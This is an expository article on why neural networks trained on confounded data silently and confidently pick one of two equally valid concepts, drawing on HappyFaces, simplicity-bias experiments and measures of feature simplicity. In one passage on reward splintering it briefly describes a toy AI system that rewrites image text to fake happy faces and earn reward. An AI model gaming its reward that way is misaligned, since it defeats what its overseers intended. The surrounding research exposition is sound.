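# Why neural networks choose between equally valid concepts silently and with high confidence

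## When the training data fit two concepts

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of labels. Programmers usually collect correctly labeled examples instead of writing its rule by hand, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the program until its labels match. Sometimes two quite different rules match every example, but training still produces only one classifier. Usually its test results don't show that a second rule would have fitted equally well, and it reports high confidence even on inputs where the two rules disagree.

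HappyFaces, a set of images that the Oxford company Aligned AI released in 2022, is an example of training data that fits two concepts. Each image is a photograph of a face with a word printed across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face has the word SAD, so a classifier can get every label right by using either the expression or the word alone. The two methods disagree on a smiling face marked SAD. Someone who wanted an emotion detector would label it happy, while someone who wanted a program for reading text in images would label it sad. Both people would have collected the same labelled images, so those images don't determine which label is correct.

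The labelled part of HappyFaces is a confounded training set, in which two features (properties of the input that a rule can use) always indicate the same label. The features here are the facial expression and the word on the picture. A smiling face marked SAD is a conflict input because its two features indicate different labels. The benchmark built on these images also includes unlabelled pictures of all four combinations, and the task is to produce two classifiers, one for expression and one for text. The final test has equal numbers of each combination. An algorithm that learned only the word and used it for both classifiers would score 100% on text and 50% on expression, an average of 75%, so only a higher average is good evidence that an algorithm learned both features.

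### The example in numbers

Let the label y be +1 for "happy" and −1 for "sad". In every training image, the printed word contributes 3y and the mouth contributes y. The word's contribution is three times larger because large capitals are easier to detect than the curve of a mouth. The training set contains only two of the four possible combinations, a happy word with a happy mouth and a sad word with a sad mouth.

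| Face | Word | Smile feature | Word feature | In training? | Label by expression | Label by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | HAPPY | +1 | +3 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Not smiling | SAD | −1 | −3 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| Smiling | SAD | +1 | −3 | No | +1 | −1 |
| Not smiling | HAPPY | −1 | +3 | No | −1 | +1 |

The simplest classifier for these inputs multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results: z = a × (word feature) + b × (smile feature). Training adjusts the weights a and b. The score z is called the logit. A positive logit means "happy" and a negative one means "sad". The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a probability of "happy". A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 3 gives about 95%, and a logit of 6 gives about 99.8%. The classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it picks, so a logit of −6 means about 99.8% confidence in "sad".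 With more than two labels, there is one logit for each, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual one here is log(1 + e^(−yz)), which is large when the classifier is confident in the wrong label and close to zero when it is confident in the right one. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A neural network is a much larger version of this classifier, with many layers of weighted sums and a non-linear operation between them. It also has to compute features such as "smile" from pixels, whereas the classifier in the two-feature example is given them.

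On both training combinations, yz works out to 3a + b. The loss therefore depends on the weights only through that one sum, and any two pairs of weights with the same sum fit the data equally well. Here are three pairs for which it equals 6:

| Weight on word (a) | Weight on smile (b) | Confidence on every training image | Output for a smiling face marked SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 99.8%, correct | 99.8% "sad" |
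| 0 | 6 | 99.8%, correct | 99.8% "happy" |
| 1 | 3 | 99.8%, correct | 50% each |

The classifier in the last row makes confident predictions on every training image but gives the two labels about equal probability on the conflict image. It fits the training data perfectly, with the same loss as the other two. If gradient descent arrives at a different classifier, the data did not force that result.

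### Concept ambiguity

The training distribution covers every image that the source of the training data could produce, including those not yet sampled. Concept ambiguity exists when two functions f and g, each a concept that someone could have meant, give the same, correct label to every input x the training distribution can produce (f(x) = g(x)) but different labels to at least one other possible input x\* (f(x\*) ≠ g(x\*)). More data from the same source therefore does not help. For example, a million more HappyFaces images with matching words would still fit both concepts.

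*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) states the condition in terms of correlation. The two concepts have a correlation of exactly 1 on the distribution that supplies the labels and less than 1 on the distribution where the classifier will be used. The paper calls this a complete spurious correlation and distinguishes it from an incomplete one, in which a few labelled examples break the pattern. If even five labelled faces carried the wrong word, one of the two concepts would give the wrong label for those five, and the data would favour the other. A network might still rely on the wrong feature, but the training data would contain evidence against it.

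*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a looser definition, which includes every function whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Any two of these functions make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so neither the training examples nor new examples from the same distribution can separate them. Concept ambiguity is the strict case, in which the two functions make identical predictions on that distribution.

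Without the phrase "a concept that someone could have meant", practically every training set would be ambiguous under the definition. Lee and colleagues, for example, built a toy problem in which the inputs are points on a plane and the labelled points lie in only two opposite quadrants. They trained a network with twenty output heads (separate final layers, each giving its own prediction) and pushed the heads to disagree on the other two quadrants. The heads learned twenty different straight boundaries, all consistent with the labels.

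Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI describes a more awkward case in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Each image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of a zero would also be enough to sort the images, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong concludes that counting only two features reflects a human judgment about which features matter, and that later unlabelled images can inform this judgment by showing which features vary independently. That seems right, and it means that a dataset's ambiguity depends on which candidate concepts are considered. In the HappyFaces case, the list of candidates is short only because people find the same two concepts obvious.

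### What it is not

Label noise is a different problem. Suppose an annotator labels one in twenty of the smiling HAPPY faces "sad". The labels now contradict one another, so no rule based on the face or the word fits them all, and the best available classifier labels such images "happy" with about 95% confidence. In HappyFaces, every label is correct under both concepts.

A conflict input also differs from an image that is itself ambiguous. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced a dataset of ambiguous images called Ambiguous-MNIST, a variant of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. A network compressed images of two different digits into short codes, then expanded a blend of those codes into a figure that could pass for either digit. The dataset has 60,000 such images for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier should divide its probability between the possible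 digits, and it can learn to do so from the training labels. In the smiling face marked SAD, both the smile and the word are clear, but the training data don't show which one determines the label.

Conflict inputs also differ from other unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a shoe shown to a digit classifier. A conflict input is unfamiliar only because it combines familiar parts in a way that never occurs in the training distribution. No rule for telling digits apart is useful for classifying a shoe, whereas both HappyFaces concepts give the conflict image a definite label, and the labels are opposite.

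These differences matter when researchers test methods for estimating uncertainty. A common test, Dirty-MNIST, combines ordinary digits, the blended digits and pictures of clothing. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes it as the primary community standard for Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single setting. The blended digits test for uncertainty that lies in the image. The clothing should produce high epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Concept ambiguity is also epistemic, but none of the three parts sets two well-learned features against each other, so even a perfect score on Dirty-MNIST would not show how a method behaves on a conflict input.

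### "Silent" and "confident"

A network "chooses" a concept only in the sense that training stopped at one function and not at another. The choice is silent if every output available in training or validation (the check on held-out examples from the same source) is the same whichever concept is chosen, including training loss, held-out accuracy and the confidences on held-out images. The three pairs of weights above meet this condition exactly. Real networks meet it only approximately, but a small difference would be of little use to a developer who has no second network to compare with the first.

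Some measurements can reveal which concept a network has chosen. Anyone who looks at the weights 2 and 0 can see that the smile plays no part. Networks with millions of weights cannot be read this directly, but Lee and colleagues point out that visualisation tools can show which region of a training image mattered to a prediction. A person could then notice that the region is the caption and not the mouth, but only if they were already looking for the problem.

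The choice is confident if the network's confidence on conflict inputs is close to its confidence on ordinary ones. A choice can be silent without being confident. The classifier with weights 1 and 3 is as silent as the others during validation, but its output drops to 50% on the smiling face marked SAD, and a user who monitors its confidence would notice. Users could get a warning before they put the classifier to use or when the first conflict input arrives, but a choice that is both silent and confident gives them neither.

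Measuring either property requires deliberately making or collecting conflict inputs. For example, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses training images in which an object and a texture indicate the same class with a set probability. At a probability of 1, the training set is confounded. The experimenters then count how often the classifier follows each cue on test images where the two conflict. Validation images that preserve the training correlation cannot provide these counts.

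### Where the question comes from

AI safety researchers were asking for such a warning before they had much experimental work on it. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, listed "ambiguity identification" as an open problem in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Soares and Fallenstein worried that if a system were taught values by example, its training set might mark scenes of happy people as good, and the simplest generalisation might be to value human-shaped things that mimic happiness. They wanted a system that would find the dimensions on which its training set gives no information and ask its operators about them.

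Two years later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight research topics. It asked how to train systems that notify people when the training data leave the classification of a new input highly underdetermined, and discussed approaches including learners that may decline to answer. Jessica Taylor's MIRI talk on the agenda, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, gave the example of a training set of house cats and dogs, which does not settle whether wild cats are cats.

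The agenda's illustration was an old story about an army neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story, this probably never happened. Other cases are better documented. Taylor and colleagues report one from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had photographed different kinds of insects on different days. The classifier sorted them by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The correlation between the two was strong but incomplete, so this case is similar to concept ambiguity but not a pure example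 of it.

Taylor and colleagues also suggested that neural networks do not flag ambiguities because they are notoriously overconfident, but this does not fully explain it. In the two-feature example, a confidence of 99.8% on training images is not excessive, since every one of those answers is correct.

Armstrong approached the same problem differently and called it model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the definition of death. For most of history, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went together, so any of them could serve as the definition. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A machine that still defined death as a stopped heart would arrest them for killing their patients. The concept had splintered because features that had always occurred together no longer did. Concept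 extrapolation tries to extend a concept to such new cases while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

Armstrong's post *Reward splintering for AI design* applies the idea to an AI system that earns reward when people click "happy" after interacting with it. In training, people who click also smile. Later, some people smile but leave without clicking, and others click at random out of boredom. The training data do not determine whether the reward was meant to track smiles or clicks. The happy and sad faces began as a toy model of this kind of problem. Armstrong says on AXRP that the system in the model gained the ability to change the text on the images, so it could put HAPPY on unsmiling faces.

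Once someone has spotted the ambiguity, a few labels can be enough to resolve it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a training set of cows on grass and camels on sand, where labelling a single image of a cow in the desert would show whether the intended concept is "animal" or "background". Their method, DivDis, trains several heads that fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled images, then asks for labels where they disagree most. On completely confounded data, DivDis with four labels from the new distribution did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. ACE, from Daniels and colleagues, also trains classifiers to disagree, but only on the images where they are most likely to differ. Both methods start with unlabelled images that include conflict inputs. An ordinary training run has no such images, so any warning of the ambiguity has to come from the network itself.

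## Experiments in which networks use only the simplest feature

A network trained on two features that always agree could use both. Its logit would then move towards zero on a conflict input, as it does for the classifier with weights 1 and 3. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested whether trained networks do this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In nearly all their experiments, the networks used only the simplest feature, and the others had no visible effect on the output. This tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label is usually called simplicity bias.

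### Linear and slab features

Shah and colleagues created synthetic data so that they could measure each feature's simplicity by counting the cuts needed to separate the labels. Each input is a list of numbers, usually fifty, and each number is one feature. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one label and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates the labels. A slab feature is harder to use because its range is divided into bands that alternate between the two labels. A feature with five bands (a 5-slab) needs four cuts, and its sign alone doesn't help predict the label.

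They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, though other researchers use other measures. A linear feature needs one piece, a 5-slab needs four, and a 7-slab needs six. One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 5-slabs, and another combined a 5-slab with 49 7-slabs. Every feature predicted the label perfectly by itself, so these are confounded training sets with fifty candidate features instead of two. Before training, the experimenters rotated the data at random, so the network received mixtures of the features and had to separate them.

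### The shuffle test

Shah and colleagues test which features a trained network uses by replacing one feature, or a group of features, in each test example with the values from another example picked at random. They leave the label and the other features unchanged. A drop in accuracy to 50% means the network depended on the shuffled features, while no change means it did not need them.

They also record the logits and the AUC, which measures how well the logits rank examples of one label above examples of the other (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is random). The logits are necessary because a feature's contribution can be too small to change the predicted label. In the two-feature example, suppose the weights are 1.8 on the word and 0.6 on the smile. The logit for a smiling face marked SAD is then −4.8, compared with −6 for an ordinary sad image. The label follows the word, just as it does with weights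 2 and 0, and confidence is still 99.2%, so only the change in the logit shows that the smile had any influence.

On the dataset with one linear feature, shuffling that feature cut the AUC to about 0.5 for every type of network tested (fully connected, convolutional and recurrent), while shuffling all 49 of the 5-slabs left it at 1.0. In the other dataset, the simplest feature was a 5-slab and the rest were 7-slabs. There the networks relied entirely on the 5-slab, even though they had ignored 5-slabs when a linear feature was available.

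Shah and colleagues then raised the number of complex features to 249, alongside a single linear one, and used a wide network with 2,000 hidden units. The AUC was again 0.5 when the linear feature was shuffled and 1.0 when the other 249 were shuffled.

The networks used only the linear feature even though they had enough capacity and data to learn the slabs. When the experimenters removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. With the linear feature present, networks trained on the synthetic data still relied on it alone when the experimenters changed the optimiser, the activation function or the size of the random starting weights, or added standard regularisation. The paper also proves a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer.

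### Digits stacked on vehicles

For a test closer to real images, Shah and colleagues placed an MNIST digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Images with one label always showed a zero above a car, and images with the other showed a one above a truck. They trained four well-known image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. Shuffling the digits reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53, while shuffling the vehicles left it at 1.00. Yet the vehicles alone are enough to classify the images well, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use. Other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result.

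The 95.4% figure points to a difference between the halves of the stacked images. "Car or truck" is a correct rule for every image, but networks learn it less reliably than "zero or one", so a developer who compared held-out accuracy would have some reason to prefer the digit rule. The noiseless synthetic data provide no such reason, because networks can learn every feature in them with 100% accuracy.

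Later work supports the stacked-image result. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports about 48% accuracy with the digits randomised and 99.9% with the photographs randomised, for both models it compares. Yunis (2026) used a harsher test in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, swapping zeros and ones so that every test image became a conflict input. A four-layer network then got nearly 100% of the labels wrong, which means it followed the digit almost every time. Swapping the vehicles had no effect. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, did not help.

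Yunis eventually got networks to use the vehicles by training repeatedly from scratch. After each round, Yunis identified the three strongest directions in every weight matrix and blocked the next network from using them. Training error was near zero in every round, but in late rounds the networks made errors on more than 70% of images when the vehicles were exchanged. Ordinary validation error had also risen. Some networks that fit the training data therefore depend heavily on the vehicle, but ordinary training did not produce them.

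### When the simple feature is sometimes wrong

Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that was less predictive than its rivals. They moved 10% of the linear feature's values into the gap between the two labels, where they carry no information, so that the best classifier using that feature alone would be 95% accurate. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, any one of which was enough for 100% accuracy. For each of six network sizes, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. Those networks scored about 94% to 95% on test data, but only about 50% once the linear feature was shuffled. They scored at least 98% on the training data, apparently because they had memorised many of the examples that couldn't be classified from the linear feature, even though any one slab would have been enough to classify them all.

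This training set is not completely confounded, and later experiments suggest that networks can stop relying on the simple feature if they see enough evidence against it. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, with the digit's colour as an easier but less accurate cue. Networks with few training examples relied on colour, and networks with many relied on shape. The noisier the colour, the fewer examples it took for networks to switch to shape. On their account, networks use a complex feature once the errors it avoids outweigh its extra complexity. In a fully confounded training set, the simple feature makes no errors, so networks would never switch.

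The optimiser can matter too. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) stacked images of digits and vehicles so that the digit matched the label in 95% of training images and the vehicle matched it in all of them. With stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of digit and vehicle was 0.8%. With Adam, a popular variant that rescales the step for each weight, it was 14%. That is still poor, but Adam made no difference in the synthetic experiments of Shah and colleagues.

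Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, using images in which every combination was equally common, and the two figures rose to 71% and 85%. The inner layers therefore contained a good deal of information about vehicles that the original output did not use, and the shuffle test cannot detect such information. For this reason, *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), which calls the stacked images the standard test of simplicity bias, recommends training a new classifier on images with randomised digits.

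Networks may learn less about the features they don't use when the confounding is complete. Yunis trained a classifier on the middle layers of networks from the early rounds, and it distinguished cars from trucks with 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis notes that this probably overstates what the networks had learned, because the added classifier was large enough to do some of the learning itself.

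### Confidence when the features conflict

Logits are more useful than accuracy for checking whether a network becomes less confident when its features conflict. When Shah and colleagues shuffled all the complex features at once, the distribution of logits for positive examples stayed essentially the same. Their shuffling replaces all of an example's complex features with those of a single other example, so in about half of the shuffled inputs, all 49 complex features indicate the wrong label and only the one linear feature indicates the right one. The networks gave these inputs scores as extreme as those for ordinary test examples.

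Shuffling the simple feature also left the logits as large as before, but about half of them now had the wrong sign. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% with no general drop in confidence.

The paper plots logits rather than confidence percentages, but its training procedure allows a rough estimate of confidence. Training could stop once the loss fell below 0.01. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an average of 0.01 corresponds to a typical probability of 99% for the correct label. If the logits do not change on conflict inputs, confidence there would also be about 99%.

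Shah and colleagues argue that a network should ideally be confident only if all its predictive features agree. They also warn that methods which use logits or softmax probabilities to detect unfamiliar data may fail because of simplicity bias. This reasoning is sound when the network relies only on the simplest feature, because if the output does not depend on the vehicle at all, neither does anything computed from the output.

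### Photographs without built-in features

In these experiments the researchers knew which features to shuffle because they had put them there. The features in ordinary photographs aren't known in advance, so Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, searched for the ones their network used. They passed each photograph through ResNet-50, a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, which turned it into 2,048 numbers. Then they trained a small network with one hidden layer on those numbers and looked for a few directions (fixed weighted sums of the numbers) that accounted for its predictions. To test the directions, they mixed the numbers from pairs of photographs, taking the values along those directions from one photograph and everything else from the other. Finally, they trained a second network on data with those directions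 removed.

The table gives their results for networks whose starting weights allow substantial feature learning. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and its two-class version contains only tench (a fish) and English springer spaniels. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds.

| Images | Chosen directions | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with everything else replaced | Accuracy with the chosen directions replaced | Accuracy of the second network |
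|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93% | 90% | 50% | 91% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 80% | 76% | 9% | 72% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 92% | 91% | 63% | 90% |

One direction out of 2,048 was almost enough to determine whether the network answered "tench" or "spaniel", and a second network did nearly as well without it. This looks like the result for digits and vehicles, but it is weaker evidence that the network chose one concept over another. Any linear classifier with two labels uses exactly one direction, and that direction can combine shape, colour and background. Nor did the second network clearly learn a different concept. Among tench and spaniel images of the same class, its logits had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first network. (For two networks trained in the ordinary way, the correlation was 0.999.)

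The logits also changed more than in the 2020 experiments. Replacing everything outside the chosen directions changed them by 25% to 34% on the three photograph sets, and by 39% on stacked digits and vehicles. A logit of 6 that fell by 30% would still give 98.5% confidence. But these averages include mixtures of two photographs with the same label, for which the logits would probably change little, so the shift on real conflicts could be larger. The evidence that confidence hardly changes is therefore stronger for synthetic features than for photographs.

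### How far the result extends

The main objection is that the clearest results come from artificial features that differ greatly in complexity. Morwani and colleagues made this complaint about earlier work, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that previous measures of simplicity bias rely on carefully controlled datasets. Telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck, and the gap between a printed word and a smile may well be smaller. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. Their 5-slab and 7-slab experiment partly addresses the objection, because the networks still used only the 5-slab when the gap in complexity was not huge (four pieces against six), but its data were also artificial.

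The effect is not confined to image networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which researchers constructed noisy datasets that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, failed to learn because of extreme simplicity bias.

A network's starting weights can change which features it learns to use. Shah and colleagues took a network that already relied on 7-slabs and trained it further on data with a linear feature added. It learned to use the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs. When they averaged its weights with random ones before the further training, it learned to use only the linear feature. A network pretrained on other data may therefore behave differently from one trained from scratch. When all the features were equally simple 5-slabs, networks with different random starting weights ended up relying on different slabs.

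In one counterexample, a network mostly used the digit rather than a supposedly simpler coloured patch. Vasudeva and colleagues added a two-by-two-pixel patch to the corner of MNIST images. The patch was red for zeros and green for ones and twos, which shared a label. At test time they switched the colours, so that patch and digit conflicted. A two-layer network trained with Adam still labelled 86% of the images according to the digit. With stochastic gradient descent the figure was 67%, but this is harder to interpret because a network that always gave the label shared by ones and twos could score about the same. The patch can be classified with a very simple rule, but it covers far fewer pixels than a digit, so the size of a feature's signal may matter as well as the shape of the boundary it requires.

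## What makes one feature simpler than another

The rule that the simplest feature wins can predict something only if researchers can measure simplicity before training. If "simplest" means whatever feature the network ended up using, the rule is true by definition. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by building slabs with a known number of straight pieces, but nobody can count the straight pieces in the boundary between smiling and unsmiling faces. *Sometimes less is more* makes the same objection to counting pieces and lists several rival definitions, but researchers have not agreed on one.

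The table applies five measures to the two-feature example, in which the word contributes 3y and the smile contributes y.

| Measure | What counts as simple | Word or smile? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | The boundary needs few straight pieces | Tie, one piece each |
| Share of parameter space | Many settings of the weights produce the rule | Word, with about 80% of the settings that fit |
| Description length | The rule takes few bits to write down | Tie, if the language already has a name for each feature |
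| Availability | The network can easily extract the feature from the input | Word, because its signal is three times larger |
| Kernel eigenvalue | Gradient descent fits the feature quickly | Word, nine times faster, but only on data that include conflict images |

The 80% comes from drawing both weights at random from the same bell curve and keeping the pairs that label the training images correctly. In about 80% of those pairs, 3a is larger than b, so they label a smiling face marked SAD as "sad".

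Counting pieces gives no answer here, and it gave the wrong one for the digits with a coloured patch in the corner.

### Four cues that fit equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared four features that can't all be ranked by counting pieces. They added colour to DSprites, a collection of images of simple shapes on a black background. Each of three labels always came with its own colour, shape, scale and range of orientations. They call this a diagonal set because the training images lie only on the diagonal of a grid of all possible combinations.

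They then tested the networks on every combination of cues and scored the answers four times, treating a different cue as correct each time. A network that follows only colour scores 100% when colour is the correct cue and 33.3% when any other cue is, the same as guessing among three labels.

A fully connected network and a vision Transformer relied almost entirely on colour. ResNet20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking varied little across ten random starts. When colour was no longer among the confounded cues, scale became dominant.

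Preferences between cues were weaker on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, where the confounded cues were ethnicity, gender and age. Ethnicity generally had the most influence, followed by gender and then age, but none of them dominated or accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the training combinations. Scimeca and colleagues therefore suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. If the networks relied on that cue most, a ranking of the labelled ones is of limited use.

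To estimate each cue's complexity, the experimenters varied the width of ResNet20 to find the smallest version that could memorise that cue's labels with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet20 relied on the cues in the same order. The estimate does not use the confounded training set, so a developer with a list of candidate cues could make it in advance. The result is good evidence that simplicity can predict which cue a network will rely on, though it covers only four cues in artificial pictures.

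### Share of parameter space

Why would networks favour cues that need few parameters? *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposes that if someone sets a network's weights at random, it will probably compute a simple function. Scimeca and colleagues use this result in the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is the length of its shortest description in bits, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, ten extra bits make the upper limit on the probability about a thousand times smaller. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives an intuition for this. A complex function typically puts more conditions on the weights, and each condition rules out some of the settings that would otherwise do.

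Scimeca and colleagues looked for signs of this in their own networks. For example, they trained some networks to follow orientation by using images with every combination of cues and labelling them by orientation. These networks also fit the confounded images. The researchers then shifted each network's weights in a random direction, retrained it on the confounded images and checked which cue it followed. Networks that had followed colour returned to colour even after large shifts. The others followed colour more as the shifts grew.

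A cue's basin of attraction is the region of parameter space from which training leads back to that cue. Colour had the widest basin, followed by shape, scale and orientation. ResNet20's reliance on the cues followed the same order, except that scale came before shape. The experimenters also connected pairs of networks by paths through parameter space along which the training loss stayed near zero. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks followed colour until close to the orientation end. On faces, the basins had the same order as the networks' reliance on the cues, but 50 rounds of retraining did not bring the networks back to any clear cue.

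This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether a basin is wide because many weight settings produce the rule or because gradient descent tends to move towards it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) separated these two effects in small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. It estimated the test accuracy of a typical weight setting among all those that fit the training data perfectly. With 30 MNIST digits, this was 28.5% for the base network, compared with 58.7% when the same network was trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient descent therefore finds atypical settings, especially when data are scarce. The paper did not test confounded features, so it is unclear how often this would change which concept a network learns.

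A feature's share of parameter space also depends on the architecture and on how large the random weights are. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) describes a test of 10,000 random networks in which a single function turned up in more than 10% of the samples when the networks used ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. No function turned up twice when they used a smooth S-shaped operation called erf and larger weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also found a weaker bias toward simple functions when large random weights put the network in what it calls the chaotic regime. However, *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that common architectures have some bias of this kind even without gradient descent.

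### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a rule in a fixed language. The shortest possible length, called Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed in general, so researchers use approximations. The length depends heavily on which language is chosen.

A function that takes less code to write can take a neural network longer to learn. The parity function multiplies a list of inputs, each +1 or −1, and a programmer can write it in one line. The staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, turned into a label by checking whether the total is negative, takes slightly longer to write. Yet *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) points out that the time needed to learn parity grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the time needed to learn the staircase grows only polynomially. Ranking the two functions by program length would therefore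 wrongly predict that parity is simpler. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) similarly warns that random networks are unlikely to produce some simple functions.

Another measure, sensitivity, handles parity better. It is the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, report that Transformers lean more strongly towards low-sensitivity functions than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. *Sometimes less is more* also found a difference between architectures. With 80,000 examples and a fixed number of training steps, a fully connected network learned a parity hidden in 22-bit strings, while a Transformer did no better than chance on 18-bit strings. The Transformer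 learned the 18-bit parity when given ten times as many steps. The two networks also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not fully explain the gap.

Marty and colleagues make the network part of the language used to describe a rule. They train it on a few examples, measure how badly it predicts the next batch, add that batch to the training data, retrain and repeat. They estimate the rule's description length as the total excess error before the network's predictions stabilize. A rule is simple on this measure if the network can learn it from few examples, so parity would count as complex.

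### Why more data does not change the winner

Marty and colleagues treat learning as a problem of compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender first transmits a model p and then corrects its predictions, at a cost of −log₂ p(y|x) bits per label. A label to which the model gave 50% costs one bit, and one to which it gave 99% costs about 0.015 bits. Part of this cost is due to randomness in the labels and is the same for every model. Without that part, the expected total is

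cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. D(p), a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of excess bits per label compared with the best possible predictions. An ideal compressor picks the model with the lowest total.

As an invented example, suppose that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.1 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes none. With 1,000 images, colour costs 200 bits and shape costs 1,100. With 100,000 images, colour costs 10,100 bits and shape still costs 1,100. The two are equal when

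N = (L_shape − L_colour) / (D_colour − D_shape) = 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000.

Suppose colour and shape are perfectly confounded and both rules predict every label correctly. D is then zero for both, so the second term disappears. Colour takes 100 bits and shape takes 1,100, whether there are a hundred images or a hundred million. The formula for the crossing point divides by zero because the lines never cross. If the network occasionally misread shape, D_shape would be above zero and the gap would grow with more data.

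Networks are not ideal compressors, but Marty and colleagues found that they behave similarly. Across their experiments, the dataset size at which trained networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the size the formula predicts. The networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal compressor switches all at once. The correlation doesn't directly test the fully confounded case, in which there is no switch to observe.

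Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, did test description length on fully confounded data. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to find the answer to a question in a passage. In two of the training sets, with passages from SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, three shortcuts always worked: the answer was in the first sentence (the position shortcut), it was in the sentence most similar to the question, and it was the only name of the right type. On passages where only one shortcut worked, both models did best when it was the position shortcut. The table gives the description length of each shortcut in thousands of bits, estimated in much the same way as by Marty and colleagues.

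| Collection and model | Position | Similar sentence | Type of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

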